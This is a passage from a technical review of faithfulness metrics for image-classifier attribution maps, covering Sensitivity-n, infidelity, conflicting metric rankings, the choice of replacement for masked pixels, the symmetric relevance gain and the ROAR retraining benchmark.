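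Adding a small term for the third pixel to the running example reproduces this crossing. Let y = min(1, i₁ + i₂) + 0.4·i₃, with all three pixels at 1. Occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.4) and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Under occlusion's ranking, i₃ is masked first, so the score drops by 0.4 after one pixel and is still down by 0.4 after two. Under the ranking from integrated gradients, i₁ and i₂ are masked first, so the drop is 0 after one pixel and 1 after two. No order gives the largest drop both after one pixel and after two.

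An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group S of n pixels,

Σᵢ∈S Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the pixels in S set to zero)

Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness with a zero reference when n is the total number of pixels. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. Without the extra term, y = min(1, i₁ + i₂) and i₃ is irrelevant. Occlusion then gives attributions of (0, 0, 0), and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The table compares the sums of these attributions with the actual drops in y.

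| Pixels masked | Actual drop | Occlusion's sum | Integrated gradients' sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| i₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| i₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i₁, i₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| i₁, i₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| i₂, i₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| i₁, i₂, i₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a single pixel is masked, occlusion is always exact, while integrated gradients is wrong for two of the three pixels. When two are masked, occlusion is off by 1 for one pair and integrated gradients is off by 0.5 for two pairs. When all three are masked, only integrated gradients is exact.

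The map (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) is exact for every pair, but it gives a negative attribution to a pixel that has no effect on the output. Satisfying Sensitivity-n at one group size therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible map.

As noted in the opening section, none of the methods that Ancona and colleagues analysed can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. Their proof relies on two pixels for which the drop in output from removing both differs from the sum of the drops from removing each alone. If a map's attributions match the separate drops, their sum can't match the joint drop. But a model can be nonlinear without having such a pair. For x₁² + x₂², occlusion and integrated gradients satisfy Sensitivity-n at every n, because the model adds a separate function of each input. The obstacle is interaction between pixels, which is common in image classifiers.

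#### The experiment

Since exact agreement isn't possible, Ancona and colleagues measured how well the sums correlated with the drops. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of features at each of several sizes, from one feature to about 80% of all features, and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The image classifiers ranged from small MNIST networks, with four different nonlinearities, to Inception V3, a large network for photographs. They also tested two film review classifiers.

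Occlusion necessarily had the highest correlation at n = 1, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. On simple models, it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized groups. The close agreement between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, mentioned earlier, comes from this experiment. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for measuring the combined effects of many features.

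On a shallow text classifier, all the methods gave the same results, and the correlation was almost perfect at nearly every n. That network nearly added up the effects of separate words, regardless of context. Inception V3 was at the other extreme. All the gradient-based methods predicted the signs of the effects poorly, and their maps contained fine-grained noise. On a network like this, red and blue patches in a heatmap are weak evidence of which pixels support or oppose the class.

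Because the groups are random, these correlations are a limited test of whether a method ranks the top pixels correctly. In a group of 10 pixels from an MNIST image, any particular pixel has a 1.3% chance of appearing, so most groups contain few or none of the highest-ranked pixels. A method could find the ten most important pixels and still have a low correlation because of errors in the rest of the map.

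A perfect correlation is also a weaker condition than the property. In the table above, the actual drops for the three pairs are 1, 0 and 0, and the sums from integrated gradients are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The correlation is 1, although two of the three sums differ from the actual drops.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error, which does penalise numbers of the wrong size:

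INFD(Φ) = average over I of (Σᵢ Iᵢ·Φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

I is a random change to the image, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses, and Φᵢ is the predicted effect per unit of change in pixel i. Lower scores are better.

The infidelity formula can be applied directly to gradients. Maps from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or occlusion already include each pixel's difference from the reference, so multiplying them by I would count that difference twice. For these maps, the tester should add up the attributions of the masked pixels instead. Dividing a map by its largest value changes its infidelity, though it is harmless in a deletion test.

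Yeh and colleagues derive the map with the lowest possible infidelity. Their formula simplifies to a linear regression of the score drops on the changes:

Φ* = (average of I·Iᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of I·[f(x) − f(x − I)])

The best map therefore depends on which changes the tester makes.

| Change to the image | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| a tiny change to one pixel at a time | the gradient |
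| one pixel at a time set to zero | occlusion |
| groups of pixels set to zero, with the weights from Shapley's formula | Shapley values |
| the whole image replaced by the reference | any complete map |

The standard in the last row is very easy to meet. A map that divides the total drop equally among all the pixels is complete, so its infidelity is zero even though it doesn't identify which pixels matter.

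For the function min(1, i₁ + i₂), with i₃ as an irrelevant third pixel, the infidelity over single pixels is 0 for occlusion and 0.17 for integrated gradients. Over pairs of pixels, it is 0.33 for occlusion and 0.17 for integrated gradients, so which method scores better depends on the group size.

Yeh and colleagues prefer to mask squares in photographs. They argue that removing scattered pixels loses little information, because the neighbouring pixels still show it. This objection also applies to the random groups in Ancona and colleagues' experiment. With squares on MNIST, integrated gradients had an infidelity of 1.88 and Kernel SHAP 1.20, while the map optimised for the test had 0.46. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients, with an infidelity of 0.15 against 0.24, although its maps can change little when the network's weights are randomised.

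An all-zero map would be a useful control for that result. It predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared drop. The published table doesn't include this value, so readers can't tell whether guided backpropagation predicted the drops better or just made smaller errors because its numbers were smaller. Infidelity is also in units of the squared score, so results from different datasets or networks aren't comparable.

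The "sensitivity" in the paper's title is a separate metric that measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. A constant map gets a perfect score on it. This metric is unrelated to Sensitivity-n, the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, or the use of "sensitivity" to mean the gradient.

### Metrics that reverse a ranking

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. One example is enough, so metrics that meet this definition may produce such reversals often or rarely in practice.

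The example has four features and a full score of 20. Masking each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attribution maps by their infidelity over single features, the score when only the top two features remain, and the drop when only the top two are masked.

| Attributions | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Remaining score (higher is better) | Drop (higher is better) |
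|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different map first. The first map is exactly right about each feature on its own, but its top two features come last on both necessity and sufficiency. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on erratic behaviour like that in the ladybug example.

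To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric in three parts:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model.
- The assessment is what counts as a good response to one comparison, such as a large drop, a high remaining score or a small prediction error.
- The aggregation turns the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them or calculating a correlation.

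They rewrite eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. AOPC and the drop for a fixed set of features have the same assessment and averaging, and differ only in their comparisons, because AOPC masks a series of growing sets. Infidelity and the subset correlation can use the same comparisons, but the first averages squared errors and the second correlates sums with drops.

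Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but the same heatmap could mean that the prediction depends on the red pixels, that those pixels are enough to produce it, or that their attribution values predict changes in the score. Which of these claims to check depends on the heatmap's intended use, so whoever chooses a metric should justify it by that use.

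Shanklin and colleagues' main case concerns the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone, while late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. However, correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. A notice meant to help applicants find errors should arguably mention the pair. If either factor alone were enough to raise the log-odds by the full 4, correcting only one would change nothing, and single-factor effects would assign zero to both. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, so the intended use can narrow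 the options without settling on one metric.

### Whether one metric could be correct

On a rival view, faithfulness is a single quantity that the metrics measure with different errors, so their disagreement calls for better measurement rather than a choice between purposes. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the metrics must define different quantities because their reconstructions recover each metric exactly. Exact recovery doesn't establish this, since two imperfect instruments can also have exact, different definitions and still estimate the same thing. Their better argument is that a heatmap has no definite claim of its own, which explains why there may be no single quantity to estimate.

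In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) bring ten metrics, including deletion, insertion and AOPC, into one framework and prove that a single map would be optimal on all of them. The proof assumes that a map exists whose summed attributions have the highest possible correlation with the score changes for every collection of masked groups.

That assumption fails even for min(1, i₁ + i₂), where i₃ is irrelevant. The groups {i₁, i₃} and {i₁, i₂} have drops of 0 and 1, so a perfect correlation requires i₂ to have a higher attribution than i₃. The groups {i₂}, {i₃} and {i₁, i₂} have drops of 0, 0 and 1, so a perfect correlation requires i₂ and i₃ to have equal attributions. A single map can meet either requirement but not both. This holds for Pearson and rank correlation, the two examples that Guo and colleagues give. They also rewrite infidelity as a correlation, which removes the penalty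 for attributions of the wrong size.

Guo and colleagues then train a network to approximate the ideal map, and report the highest overall faithfulness across the ten metrics on 12 tasks. They used the same ten metrics to select the maps the network learned from, so the result shows that a good compromise among the metrics is possible, but not that they measure the same thing.

An experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports choosing a metric to suit its use. They trained two classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs, each next to a caption, so that one classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw attribution maps and had to work out which half the model used. They were right 47% of the time with gradients, 53% with integrated gradients, and 88% with a map optimised for low infidelity. The infidelity test masked the left or right half of the image, the same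 halves people had to choose between. The study is small, and it doesn't show that infidelity measured with other changes to the image would help as much.

Once a user has fixed the question, the replacement and the output to record, one metric may well be correct for that question. But it can't fairly compare a method that optimises it with methods that don't. Optimising the metric gives occlusion an advantage on single-pixel correlation, SEAMS an advantage on sufficiency, and the optimised maps of Yeh and colleagues an advantage on infidelity. A second metric that none of the methods optimises gives a fairer comparison.

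| The user's question | Suitable metric | What to decide or check |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels does the classifier lose the class without? | deletion or AOPC; the drop at a fixed k if the number of pixels is fixed | where to stop masking |
| Which small part of the image is enough for the class? | insertion or least relevant first; the remaining score at a fixed k | whether the class or the score must survive |
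| Which pixels matter most on their own? | single-pixel correlation | shared evidence will not show up |
| Do the attributions of a group track its combined effect? | subset correlation at several values of n | correlation ignores errors of scale |
| How far would the score fall if a region disappeared? | infidelity with regions of that size | compare with a map of zeros; for one known region, mask it directly |
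| How would the score respond to slight changes in pixel values? | infidelity with tiny changes | compare gradients, not contributions |
| Did the model use the object or its background? | infidelity with each of the two parts masked | this needs an outline of the object |
| Does the map mark what a person would point to? | overlap with a hand-drawn box or outline | this measures plausibility, not faithfulness |

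## Choosing what replaces the masked pixels

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a tester who removes part of a photograph has to fill the gap. The class score then depends on the filling as well as on what is missing. Most masking tests paint over the removed area, but vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, allow testers to partly avoid the effect of the filling. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, includes a test that drops patches from the transformer's attention computation instead of painting over them.

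### What each replacement removes and leaves behind

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | colour and texture | the outline of the mask; no change where the image is already black |
| Mean colour of the dataset | colour and texture | a fainter outline; little change where the image is close to that colour |
| Mean colour of the image or segment | texture | the overall colour; object outlines, if each segment has its own mean |
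| Blur | fine detail | colours and large shapes |
| Noise | colour and shape | a new speckled texture; results vary from draw to draw |
| Shuffled pixels | shape | the original colours, out of place |
| Simple inpainting | detail that the surroundings don't predict | whatever the surrounding pixels imply |
| Patch from another photograph | the original content | evidence for other classes |

Filling masked segments with their mean colour can leave the object recognisable. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability, divided it into segments and covered all but one. The probability was still 77% when they filled each covered segment with its own mean colour, but only 9% when they filled the segments with black. The segments followed the edges in the photograph, so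 filling them with their mean colours left the dog's shape visible. Smaller segments hide even less because their colours are more uniform. Using one colour for every covered segment hides the edges between them, but the boundary with the visible part remains, and the classifier may associate the chosen colour with a class.

Blur has a similar weakness when the evidence is thin and the highlighted region is small. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares several types of network, each with its own explanation method, on maps of defects in silicon wafers. Zero is a natural fill in these maps because it encodes the background. Switching from zero to a light blur moved one transformer, Swin-Tiny, from the middle of the deletion ranking to the bottom. According to the paper, a small, well-placed highlight can score badly under blur because the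 blurred neighbours may still show enough of the defect.

A fill that looks empty to a person may still affect the classifier's prediction. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images that contained nothing but a single fill, and the network confidently predicted a class for most of the fills.

The effect of a fill also depends on how the network was trained. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) masked random patches and recorded how quickly the probability of the original class fell in two ResNet50 networks. When the patches were filled with the mean colour, the probability soon fell in the standard network. It stayed high in the other, even with much of the image missing, because that network's training had included heavily altered images and it had learned to ignore flat patches. Patches from other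 training photographs lowered the probability steeply because they gave the network contradictory evidence.

The choice of fill mattered most by the study's measure of variation, at 0.188, followed by the number of patches at 0.074, the network at 0.055 and the shape of the patches at 0.037. The effect of the fill also depended on the patches. Flat colours preserved the original class better with a few large patches, while inpainting did so better with many small ones, which are easier to fill convincingly. Describing a test as "mean colour" or "inpainting" is therefore incomplete without the patch size.

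### A reversal with two pixels

Changing the replacement can reverse the correct order of the pixels even when the model stays the same. Suppose the class score is

S = 2x₁ + 4x₂

and the image has x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The score is 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4. Across the dataset, the first pixel averages 0.8 and the second 0.1.

| Treatment of a masked pixel | Drop from masking pixel 1 | Drop from masking pixel 2 | Mask first |
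|---|---|---|---|
| set to black | 1.8 | 1.6 | pixel 1 |
| set to its dataset mean | 0.2 | 1.2 | pixel 2 |
| replace with uniform noise from 0 to 1 | 0.8 on average | −0.4 on average | pixel 1 |
| add uniform noise from 0 to 1 | −1.0 on average | −2.0 on average | pixel 1 |

Pixel 1 is bright, so turning it black has a large effect. But setting it to its mean hardly changes it, because it is bright in most images. Pixel 2 is unusually bright for its position and has the larger weight. Both rankings are correct for the model, because pixel 1 contributes more compared with a black image and pixel 2 contributes more compared with an average one.

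Replacing pixel i in the input to a linear model with the value rᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Replacing the pixel with noise therefore has the same average effect as replacing it with the noise's mean, here 0.5. If the noise is added to the pixel instead, the change in score doesn't depend on xᵢ, because the original value cancels out.

### Why a matching reference helps

On a linear model, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion with reference r also give pixel i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). If the test replaces masked pixels with their values in r, each attribution equals the drop in the model's output from masking that pixel, so no other ranking can do better on the test.

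In the two-pixel example, integrated gradients ranks pixel 1 first with a black reference and pixel 2 first with the dataset mean as its reference. Each reference has the better AOPC when the test masks with the same value, by 1.73 to 1.67 for black and 0.87 to 0.53 for the mean. A study that tried only one of these combinations could report that integrated gradients scored well or badly, when the result came from the choice of reference.

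On a deep network, replacing masked pixels with the attribution method's reference values no longer guarantees that the method ranks pixels best, but it keeps some of its advantage. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the network's output on the original image and its output on the reference. If the reference is also the replacement, as black is on MNIST, this sum equals the total drop in output when every pixel is masked.

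Blücher and colleagues used Shapley values to measure the advantage of computing and testing attributions with the same fill. In eight comparisons, covering four fills and two scores, the matching fill came first six times and trailed by less than 0.002 the other two. When the test used inpainting, Shapley values computed with the same inpainting scored 0.47, while those computed with mean colour, the worst mismatch, scored 0.40. That gap is large enough to change the order of two methods with similar scores. But even the mismatched version beat the 0.35 scored by LRP, the best of the methods that need less computation. Matching alone therefore did not explain the success of Shapley values.

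Integrated gradients can also score badly when its reference matches the replacement pixels. Kakati and Puhan tested it on two VMamba networks by masking pixels with the mean colour and subtracting the MoRF area from the LeRF area, so higher scores are better. With a mean-colour reference, it scored 0.42 on the smaller network and 0.49 on the larger. With the average of four noise references, it scored 2.54 and 2.68.

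This difference must come mainly from the network's nonlinearity. The path of integration passes through different images for the two kinds of reference, and the gradients differ there. The colour of the references can't explain it, because uniform noise averages mid-grey, which is not far from the mean colour of photographs. On a linear model, the two would therefore give similar maps if the tester averaged enough noise images. Averaging four maps also reduces random error, but that is not the whole explanation, because on a separate set of images a single blurred reference scored 2.11 and the mean-colour reference 0.32. Matching gives a method the right end point, but integrated gradients also depends on the gradients along the path.

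Both effects complicate comparisons of references. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) replaced masked pixels with the dataset's mean colour and averaged deletion scores over six combinations of dataset and network. Integrated gradients scored 0.264 with a black reference, 0.127 with one noise reference and 0.090 with 16 (lower is better). They attribute the difference to the black reference giving dark pixels no credit. But the noise also averages to mid-grey, which is usually closer than black to the mean colour used for masking. The results on VMamba suggest that this similarity is not the main reason for the improvement, but repeating the test with black as the replacement would show how much it contributes.

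### Eleven replacements on the same network

Picard and colleagues varied the replacement more widely than most studies do. Their paper, dated June 2024 and posted in December 2025, compares deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For insertion, they used 11 replacements and a total of 14,000 explanations. The replacements were:

- one colour: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median, or the mean of the individual image;
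- noise: uniform or normal;
- shuffled pixels, drawn from the whole image or from nearby;
- a scrambled spectrum, in which they described the image as a sum of wave patterns and shuffled either the strengths of the waves or their positions.

The deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement, so a tester could favour a method by choosing a replacement that improves its rank. The insertion ranking was much more stable. On a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, the deletion ranking was as unstable as on the ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less stable.

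Picard and colleagues argue against preferring insertion for its steadiness. They measured the distance between the network's internal features for each partly masked image and those for the nearest training image. A large distance means the image is out of distribution, or unlike the images the network learned from. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly similar to the training images.

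A good pixel ranking lowers the deletion score within a few steps of the intact photograph, while insertion starts from the replacement alone, which is unlike the images the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues suggest that the methods that score best on insertion are those that make the image resemble the training images fastest, and that these tend to be the same methods whichever replacement is used. If so, the stable ranking of methods under insertion reflects how the network responds to unfamiliar images as much as which pixels it uses for the photograph.

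This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the usefulness of the restored pixels from the familiarity of the image, since a method that restores the most useful pixels first might also make the image familiar soonest. The 80% figure also depends on where one draws the line between familiar and unfamiliar, so it is less certain than the contrast between the two tests.

### The linear results and a sign error

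Picard and colleagues give two results for linear models, both mentioned in the opening section. The result for zero replacement holds, but the one for noise needs correcting.

Suppose an image has n pixels and masking pixel i lowers the score by cᵢ. The pixel that the tester masks in position j is missing from n − j + 1 of the masked images. Adding up the scores after every step therefore gives

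Σₖ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) = n · f(x) − Σⱼ (n − j + 1) · c₍ⱼ₎

where c₍ⱼ₎ is the drop from the pixel in position j. Lower is better for deletion, so the best order puts the largest drops first, where they have the largest multipliers.

With zero as the replacement, cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. Gradient-times-input gives these values, as do occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero reference. RISE gives half of each value plus the same constant for every pixel, which leaves the ranking unchanged. All four methods are therefore optimal, as the paper states.

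For the noise case, the paper adds a random value between 0 and 1 to each masked pixel and concludes that the plain gradient is optimal, with the largest weights first. But the noise averages ½, so masking a pixel with a positive weight raises the score by ½wᵢ on average. In the formula, cᵢ = −½wᵢ, so the best order runs from the lowest weight to the highest. Ranking by the signed gradient reverses this order and gives the worst possible deletion score.

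The two-pixel example confirms this. The gradient ranks pixel 2 first, and masking in that order takes the average score from 3.4 to 5.4 and then 6.4. Masking pixel 1 first takes it from 3.4 to 4.4 and then 6.4, which is lower overall. The published proof applies an inequality about orderings in the wrong direction. It makes the same mistake in the zero case, but a missing minus sign cancels it there.

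If the noise averaged zero, a linear model's expected score would not change, so every ranking would tie. The weights would still determine how much the score varied, so a test that measured the absolute change in score would favour ranking pixels by absolute gradient.

The correction doesn't affect the paper's broader conclusion that no single ranking is optimal for both replacements. However, the result doesn't explain the experiment with uniform noise, because Picard and colleagues replaced the pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. On a linear model, replacing pixels with this noise has the same average effect as filling them with mid-grey.

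### Removing information or keeping images familiar

Picard and colleagues propose that a replacement should remove the information in the masked region without producing images too unlike the training data. They measure removal by how far the network's logits fall as the replacement covers the image, and unlikeness by the distance from the resulting image to the nearest training image.

None of the existing replacements did well at both removing information and keeping images familiar. The ones that removed more information produced stranger images. The dog in flat colours shows how a replacement can keep an image familiar but leave evidence in place. Filling the gap with generated content has the same problem, since a convincing fill can restore the evidence the tester wanted to remove.

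Their remedy is to make a replacement for each network. They look for an image that produces zero activity in the layer just before the output, so that the logits come only from the final layer's constant biases. To keep the image from turning into meaningless noise, they fix the strength of each wave pattern at its average over the dataset and adjust only the positions of the waves:

φ* = the φ that minimises ‖h(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}))‖²

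Here r is the waves' fixed strengths, φ is their positions, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and h gives the activity in the layer before the output. The tester runs this search once per network and then replaces masked pixels with pixels from the resulting image. The images differ greatly between networks, which supports the view that no single fill is empty for every network.

The new replacement removed more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data, but its design makes good results on both measures likely. An image that produces no activity in the layer before the output will produce low logits if the biases are small. In that layer, its distance from the nearest training image can't be larger than the activity of the least active training image.

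Most images in a masking test are part photograph and part replacement. The search guarantees nothing about these mixtures, because a network's response to a mixture isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. The search may also stop at an imperfect solution, as the paper acknowledges. And a better trade-off doesn't show that a test using the replacement ranks attribution methods correctly. Checking this would require a network whose important pixels were already known. The model-specific image is a useful addition to a set of replacements, but the evidence doesn't justify using it alone.

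### Combining the two masking orders

Blücher and colleagues tried to make the score less dependent on the replacement instead of searching for a better one. They start from the area under the curve for random masking, R. A fill that quickly destroys the prediction gives a low R, and one that leaves it intact gives a high R. If the test records probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, R limits how far any method can improve on a random order:

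gain with the most relevant pixels first = R − MoRF area, at most R

gain with the least relevant pixels first = LeRF area − R, at most 1 − R

If R is 0.2, even a perfect ranking can gain only 0.2 in the MoRF test, but it can gain up to 0.8 in the LeRF test. If R is 0.7, the MoRF test has more room. Adding the two gains cancels R and gives the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = LeRF area − MoRF area

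Its upper limit is 1 whatever the replacement, and a random order scores zero on average.

Blücher and colleagues ranked several gradient-based methods, LRP and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. They used 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four numbers of patches and two versions of ResNet50. The MoRF test produced 17 different rankings and the LeRF test produced 23. In one example comparing three methods, integrated gradients came first in the MoRF test when patches from training photographs filled the gaps, and last when generated content did. In the LeRF test, it came last with the training patches and first with the generated content.

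SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and these disagreed only on the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The scores also varied less with SRG. Across the 40 set-ups, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain.

The experiment also supports the argument about room for improvement. As R rose, the gaps between methods grew in the MoRF test (correlation 0.88) and shrank in the LeRF test (correlation −0.92). When R was low, the random order beat established methods in both tests. Someone who reports only MoRF or only LeRF results can use R to judge whether the test could separate the methods.

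But cancelling R doesn't cancel every effect of the replacement. Suppose a method ranks pixel 1 first in the two-pixel example. If the average includes the starting score, the areas are as follows.

| Replacement | LeRF area | MoRF area | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 1.73 | 1.67 | +0.07 |
| dataset mean | 2.53 | 2.87 | −0.33 |

The ranking is better than random with one fill and worse than random with the other. SRG removes differences in how quickly the fills damage the prediction overall, but not differences in which pixels matter most under each fill.

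Picard and colleagues found such instability when they calculated SRG for 12 attribution methods with 10 different fills on a ResNet50. The ranking of the methods was as unstable as for deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to the fills used there, none of which, in their view, removed a lot of information.

Other differences between the studies could also matter. Twelve methods have far more possible orderings than the handful that Blücher and colleagues ranked. Picard and colleagues also define their tests with logits, not probabilities. Logits have no fixed upper or lower limit, so the argument that SRG always leaves the same room for improvement doesn't apply to them. Testing both sets of fills with both logits and probabilities would show which difference matters.

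Kakati and Puhan's results provide a separate check because their score has the same form as SRG. With mean-colour replacement, their method MambaLIFT, an extension of DeepLIFT, beat MambaLRP, a version of LRP, by 0.28 on the smaller VMamba network and 0.09 on the larger. With blur, the 95% confidence intervals for its lead were 0.00 to 0.12 on the smaller network and −0.03 to 0.09 on the larger. Kakati and Puhan had chosen both methods' settings by their scores with mean-colour replacement, which may partly explain why the lead was smaller with blur. SRG is a better summary than either area alone, but a tester who uses it still needs more than one replacement.

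### Reporting and varying the replacement

A published comparison should describe the replacement precisely enough for others to reproduce it. "Zero" can mean black, mid-grey or the mean colour, depending on the preprocessing. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, "black" and "white" are values of −10 and 10 on a normalised scale, both outside the range of the test images. Readers also need to know whether noise replaced the pixels or was added to them, how strong any blur was, whether a mean came from the dataset, the image or the segment, and how large the patches were.

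Using several kinds of replacement is better than using one. Black, white and grey all fill the masked region with a flat colour and give it a sharp outline, so getting similar results with all three is little evidence that blur or inpainting would give the same results. A reasonable set for photographs is the dataset's mean colour, a strong blur and a simple form of inpainting. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues chose simple inpainting to avoid adding visual artefacts.

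For each type of replacement, the tester should also replace pixels in random order and record the classifier's output on a fully replaced image. If the score drops sharply as soon as random pixels are replaced, the MoRF test can show little difference between the methods. If the fully replaced image still gets a high score for the original class, the replacement hasn't removed the evidence for that class.

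The tester should choose the set of replacements before seeing the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat searching commonly accepted settings for the one that favours a particular method as an attack on the evaluation, and the replacement is an easy setting to exploit. Any tuning of the attribution methods should also use more than one replacement, because tuning with only one will favour that replacement.

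The attribution method's reference should be varied separately, because changing it can alter the map almost completely. When Kakati and Puhan switched their method's reference from mean colour to black, the average difference in class score being attributed fell only from 8.94 to 8.93, but the rank correlation between the two sets of maps was just 0.11.

A grid of tests can separate the effect of the reference from that of the replacement. The rows are references, such as black, mean colour and noise, and the columns are replacements, such as black, mean colour and blur. Every cell uses the same images, network and masking steps. If a method scores best only where its reference matches the replacement, the match probably explains its lead. If one reference scores best in every column, it is much harder to attribute the result to the replacement.

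## Separating lost evidence from unfamiliar images

A classifier may give a masked photograph a lower score only because the photograph is unlike its training images. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to the test of Samek and colleagues, but they considered the problem smaller for linear and logistic models, which are too simple for a missing feature to cause strange interactions. Deep networks can also give unfamiliar images scores that are too high. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which a classifier of handwritten digits assigned 91% confidence to its prediction for an image of pure noise.

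In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. This reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch on photographs masked in the same way, reached 63.5%, recovering 63 of the 76 percentage points lost. The second network may have learned to use evidence that the first ignored, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the first network's loss came from the images being unfamiliar. But the masked photographs still held most of the information needed to classify them.

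### Why scattered masks do so much damage

A convolutional network starts by passing small filters over the image, and a masked pixel changes the output at every position where a filter covers it. In VGG-16, the filters cover 3 by 3 pixels. Masking 10% of the pixels at random therefore affects about 61% of the filter positions (1 − 0.9⁹), while masking a square block of the same area affects only about 11%. Each isolated black pixel also creates a sharp spot rarely found in photographs, and the later layers receive these false edges from all over the image.

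This gives scattered rankings an advantage unrelated to finding the right pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* compared six attribution methods with random masking on ImageNet, using both black and noise as replacements. Random masking lowered the class score quickly at first, faster than Grad-CAM did, but its advantage faded as more pixels were masked. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and the plain gradient did best. Their top-ranked pixels are isolated, like those in a random mask, while the other three methods mask adjacent pixels.

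A second experiment in the study masked the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, but in random order. The score fell faster than when pixels were masked in Grad-CAM's order or at random across the whole image. The difference from Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the chosen pixels had been masked. At that point, on average, half of the masked pixels were ones that Grad-CAM's order would have masked later.

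Shuffling discards part of Grad-CAM's ranking, so it should not improve the score on a test of that ranking. But Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and the order within the top region may carry little information. If so, shuffling loses little and isolates the masked pixels. The region still matters, because the shuffled order also beat the fully random one. The study lists as a limitation that the masked area, the isolation of the pixels and their number could not be varied independently.

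A useful control is to rank an image's pixels using the map that the same method produced for a different photograph. The masks keep the method's typical texture but no longer depend on the image being tested.

### Training a new network on masked images

Hooker and colleagues turned their comparison into a benchmark called ROAR, for "RemOve And Retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
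2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images. Lower is better, because the map has then removed more of the information that a network could use.

They tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Together with a companion test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, this required training 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 modified datasets. Few groups have the computing power for that. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used the tiny images of CIFAR-10 because comparing eight methods took 120 training runs, too many to do on ImageNet.

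With intact images, the networks' accuracy was 76.7% on ImageNet, 84.5% on Food 101 and 66.7% on Birdsnap. The table shows the accuracy in per cent after removal and retraining.

| Order of removal | ImageNet, 10% removed | ImageNet, 50% | ImageNet, 90% | Food 101, 90% | Birdsnap, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
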